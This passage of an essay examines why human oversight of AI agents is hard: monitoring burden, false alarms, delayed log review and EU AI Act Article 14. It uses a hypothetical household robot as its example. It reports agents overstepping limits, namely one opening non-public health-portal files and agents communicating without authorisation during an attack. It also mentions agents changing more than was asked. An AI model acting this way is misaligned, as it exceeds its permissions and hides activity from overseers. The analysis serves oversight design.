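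Interrupting also requires someone to be watching. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Gaube and colleagues point out that people are bad at passive monitoring over long periods. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in mid-2025 rarely watched their agents work, and most did not routinely read the agent's reasoning.

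Developers in the later surveys describe themselves as more active. Wu and colleagues found that 57% watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, and Salerno and colleagues found that 69.2% of practitioners said they interrupted or redirected agents. These answers don't necessarily conflict with the earlier ones, because someone who checks only occasionally can still interrupt an agent. But occasional checks are inadequate for a robot that can cause harm in two seconds.

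An agent can reduce this burden by asking the user for clarification. On complex tasks, Claude Code did this more often than users interrupted it. But asking can't catch every misunderstanding. If Jeeves's language model detects no ambiguity in "leave it", nothing prompts Jeeves to ask what it means.

### Ten thousand alarms

Alarms can direct people's attention to the right moments, but someone has to check them. With the error rates used earlier, a monitor raises about 10,000 alarms per million actions, and nearly all are false. At two minutes each, checking them takes about 333 hours, and the reviewer encounters a real problem about once every three and a half hours.

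Jeeves takes 1,000 actions a day, so one household would spread these 333 hours of checking alarms over nearly three years, at about 20 minutes a day. A manufacturer checking the alarms for 1,000 such robots would have 333 hours of work every day, and would need about 42 people working eight hours each without a break.

Even then, the manufacturer couldn't assume that these people would recognise the real alarms. If they did no better than Anthropic's testers, they would pick out about 13 of the 95. Trained staff with a clear procedure should do better, but the long run of false alarms makes that harder, as the falling refusal rate in the tester study suggests.

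The robot also has to wait safely during the two minutes. If it carries on, the reviewer may find a problem too late to prevent the damage, but pausing for a false alarm could leave the father sitting in a cooling bath.

### Records that nobody reads in time

Reviewing afterwards does not delay the robot, but it gives reviewers a great deal to read. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 after coding agents arrived. A reviewer who spent 40 hours a week reading that code would have 7 to 14 seconds per line.

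Some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed took shortcuts when checking agents' work. They treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was right, or assumed that the agent had followed its written plan. But an agent's actions can differ from even a clear, sensible plan. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions.

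Delay can weaken human oversight, as an incident at OpenAI illustrates. On 18 June 2026, one of the company's agents opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least six weeks later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the event. Faster review could have shortened the time before OpenAI knew. Better monitoring would not have removed the delay after that, which depends on who has the authority and the duty to inform the people affected.

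The other incident is the attack on Hugging Face in July. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. At one minute each, one person would need nearly 1,170 hours to read them all, which is more than half a working year.

But nobody needed to read all the messages. If only one in a hundred had mentioned the attack, a random sample of 300 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one that did, and reading the sample would have taken five hours. A program could have helped even more by flagging every message between agents. They were supposed to be working separately, so any such message was a warning sign, whatever its content.

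As described earlier, OpenAI noticed unauthorised communication in May but didn't start a broader investigation until July. It had some of the information, and the loop failed at interpreting it or deciding what to do.

Kumar and Jha write that readable records on their own produce "data, not oversight". This is a fair description of records that nobody reads until the harm is done, though they are still worth keeping because investigators can use them to establish what happened, whom to tell and what to change. But a designer can't rely on them to prevent the first occurrence of a harm unless a person or program reads them in time to act. One solution, which OpenAI has proposed for training runs, is to pause the agent when nobody responds to an alarm.

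### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that select job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must enable the overseer to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect when it behaves abnormally;
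- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

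The list matches an overseer's needs quite well. The phrase "a safe state" also allows Jeeves to lower the father gently before it switches off. But Article 14 sets no minimum rate at which overseers must catch mistakes. A company could provide a clear display, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button, and still have overseers who approve most of the dangerous actions.

The law doesn't generally require a person to approve every action, although two people must confirm certain biometric identifications. This flexibility seems right. Anthropic argues that requiring approval of every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but the results from its testers support the argument. So does the missing-gate problem in workflows, where a human step can exist without controlling anything important.

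### Noticing that the specification is wrong

People are hard to replace because they can notice when a specification asks for the wrong thing. A proof can't show this, since it takes the specification as given. Suppose a verifier has proved that Jeeves always switches off within two seconds of a stop request. If switching off makes Jeeves drop a pan of hot oil, the proof is still correct, but anyone in the kitchen can see that the rule needs to change.

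People seem to be better at this kind of judgement than at checking commands. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code reject only 3% of its permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Rejecting a plan doesn't prove good judgement, since the user may have changed their mind, but it does show that people don't approve everything automatically.

Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the reasons developers gave for intervening. The most common was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), while 51% intervened because it changed more than they asked. Only 34% intervened because it was about to run a risky command. Developers can notice a misunderstanding just by comparing the agent's work with what they wanted, but they need to predict a command's effects to judge its risk.

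A sensible division of labour would therefore have software settle whatever a precise rule can decide, such as whether a payment has approval for its exact amount, and reserve people's limited attention for plans, ambiguous requests and changes to the rules. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that many developers already concentrate their supervision in planning, before the agent starts. One developer described agents that then ran for days without interruption.

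But people may be reluctant to settle matters in advance. In another part of the experiment by Yan, 35 participants wrote rules for the assistant before the simulated day began. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When the assistant later asked about actions that nobody had requested, they approved 67% of them. Their rules and refusals together blocked 40% of unrequested actions, while participants who had no rules and decided each case as it arose blocked 60%.

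It isn't clear why. Writing the rules may have made people feel protected, but Yan also recruited extra participants only for this group, so the groups may have differed from the start. Participants reported a strong sense of control under every arrangement, which suggests that designers shouldn't treat that feeling as evidence of actual control.

Noticing a bad rule also changes nothing until someone rewrites it. Gaube and colleagues distinguish people who correct single outputs as they appear from people who study many cases and redesign the system. Jeeves's owner can step in to save one dinner, but only the manufacturer can change the rule about hot pans in every robot it has sold. The manufacturer therefore needs a way for owners to report the problem and someone with the authority to act on their reports. The old proof won't cover the new rule, so the verifier then has to check the robot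 again.
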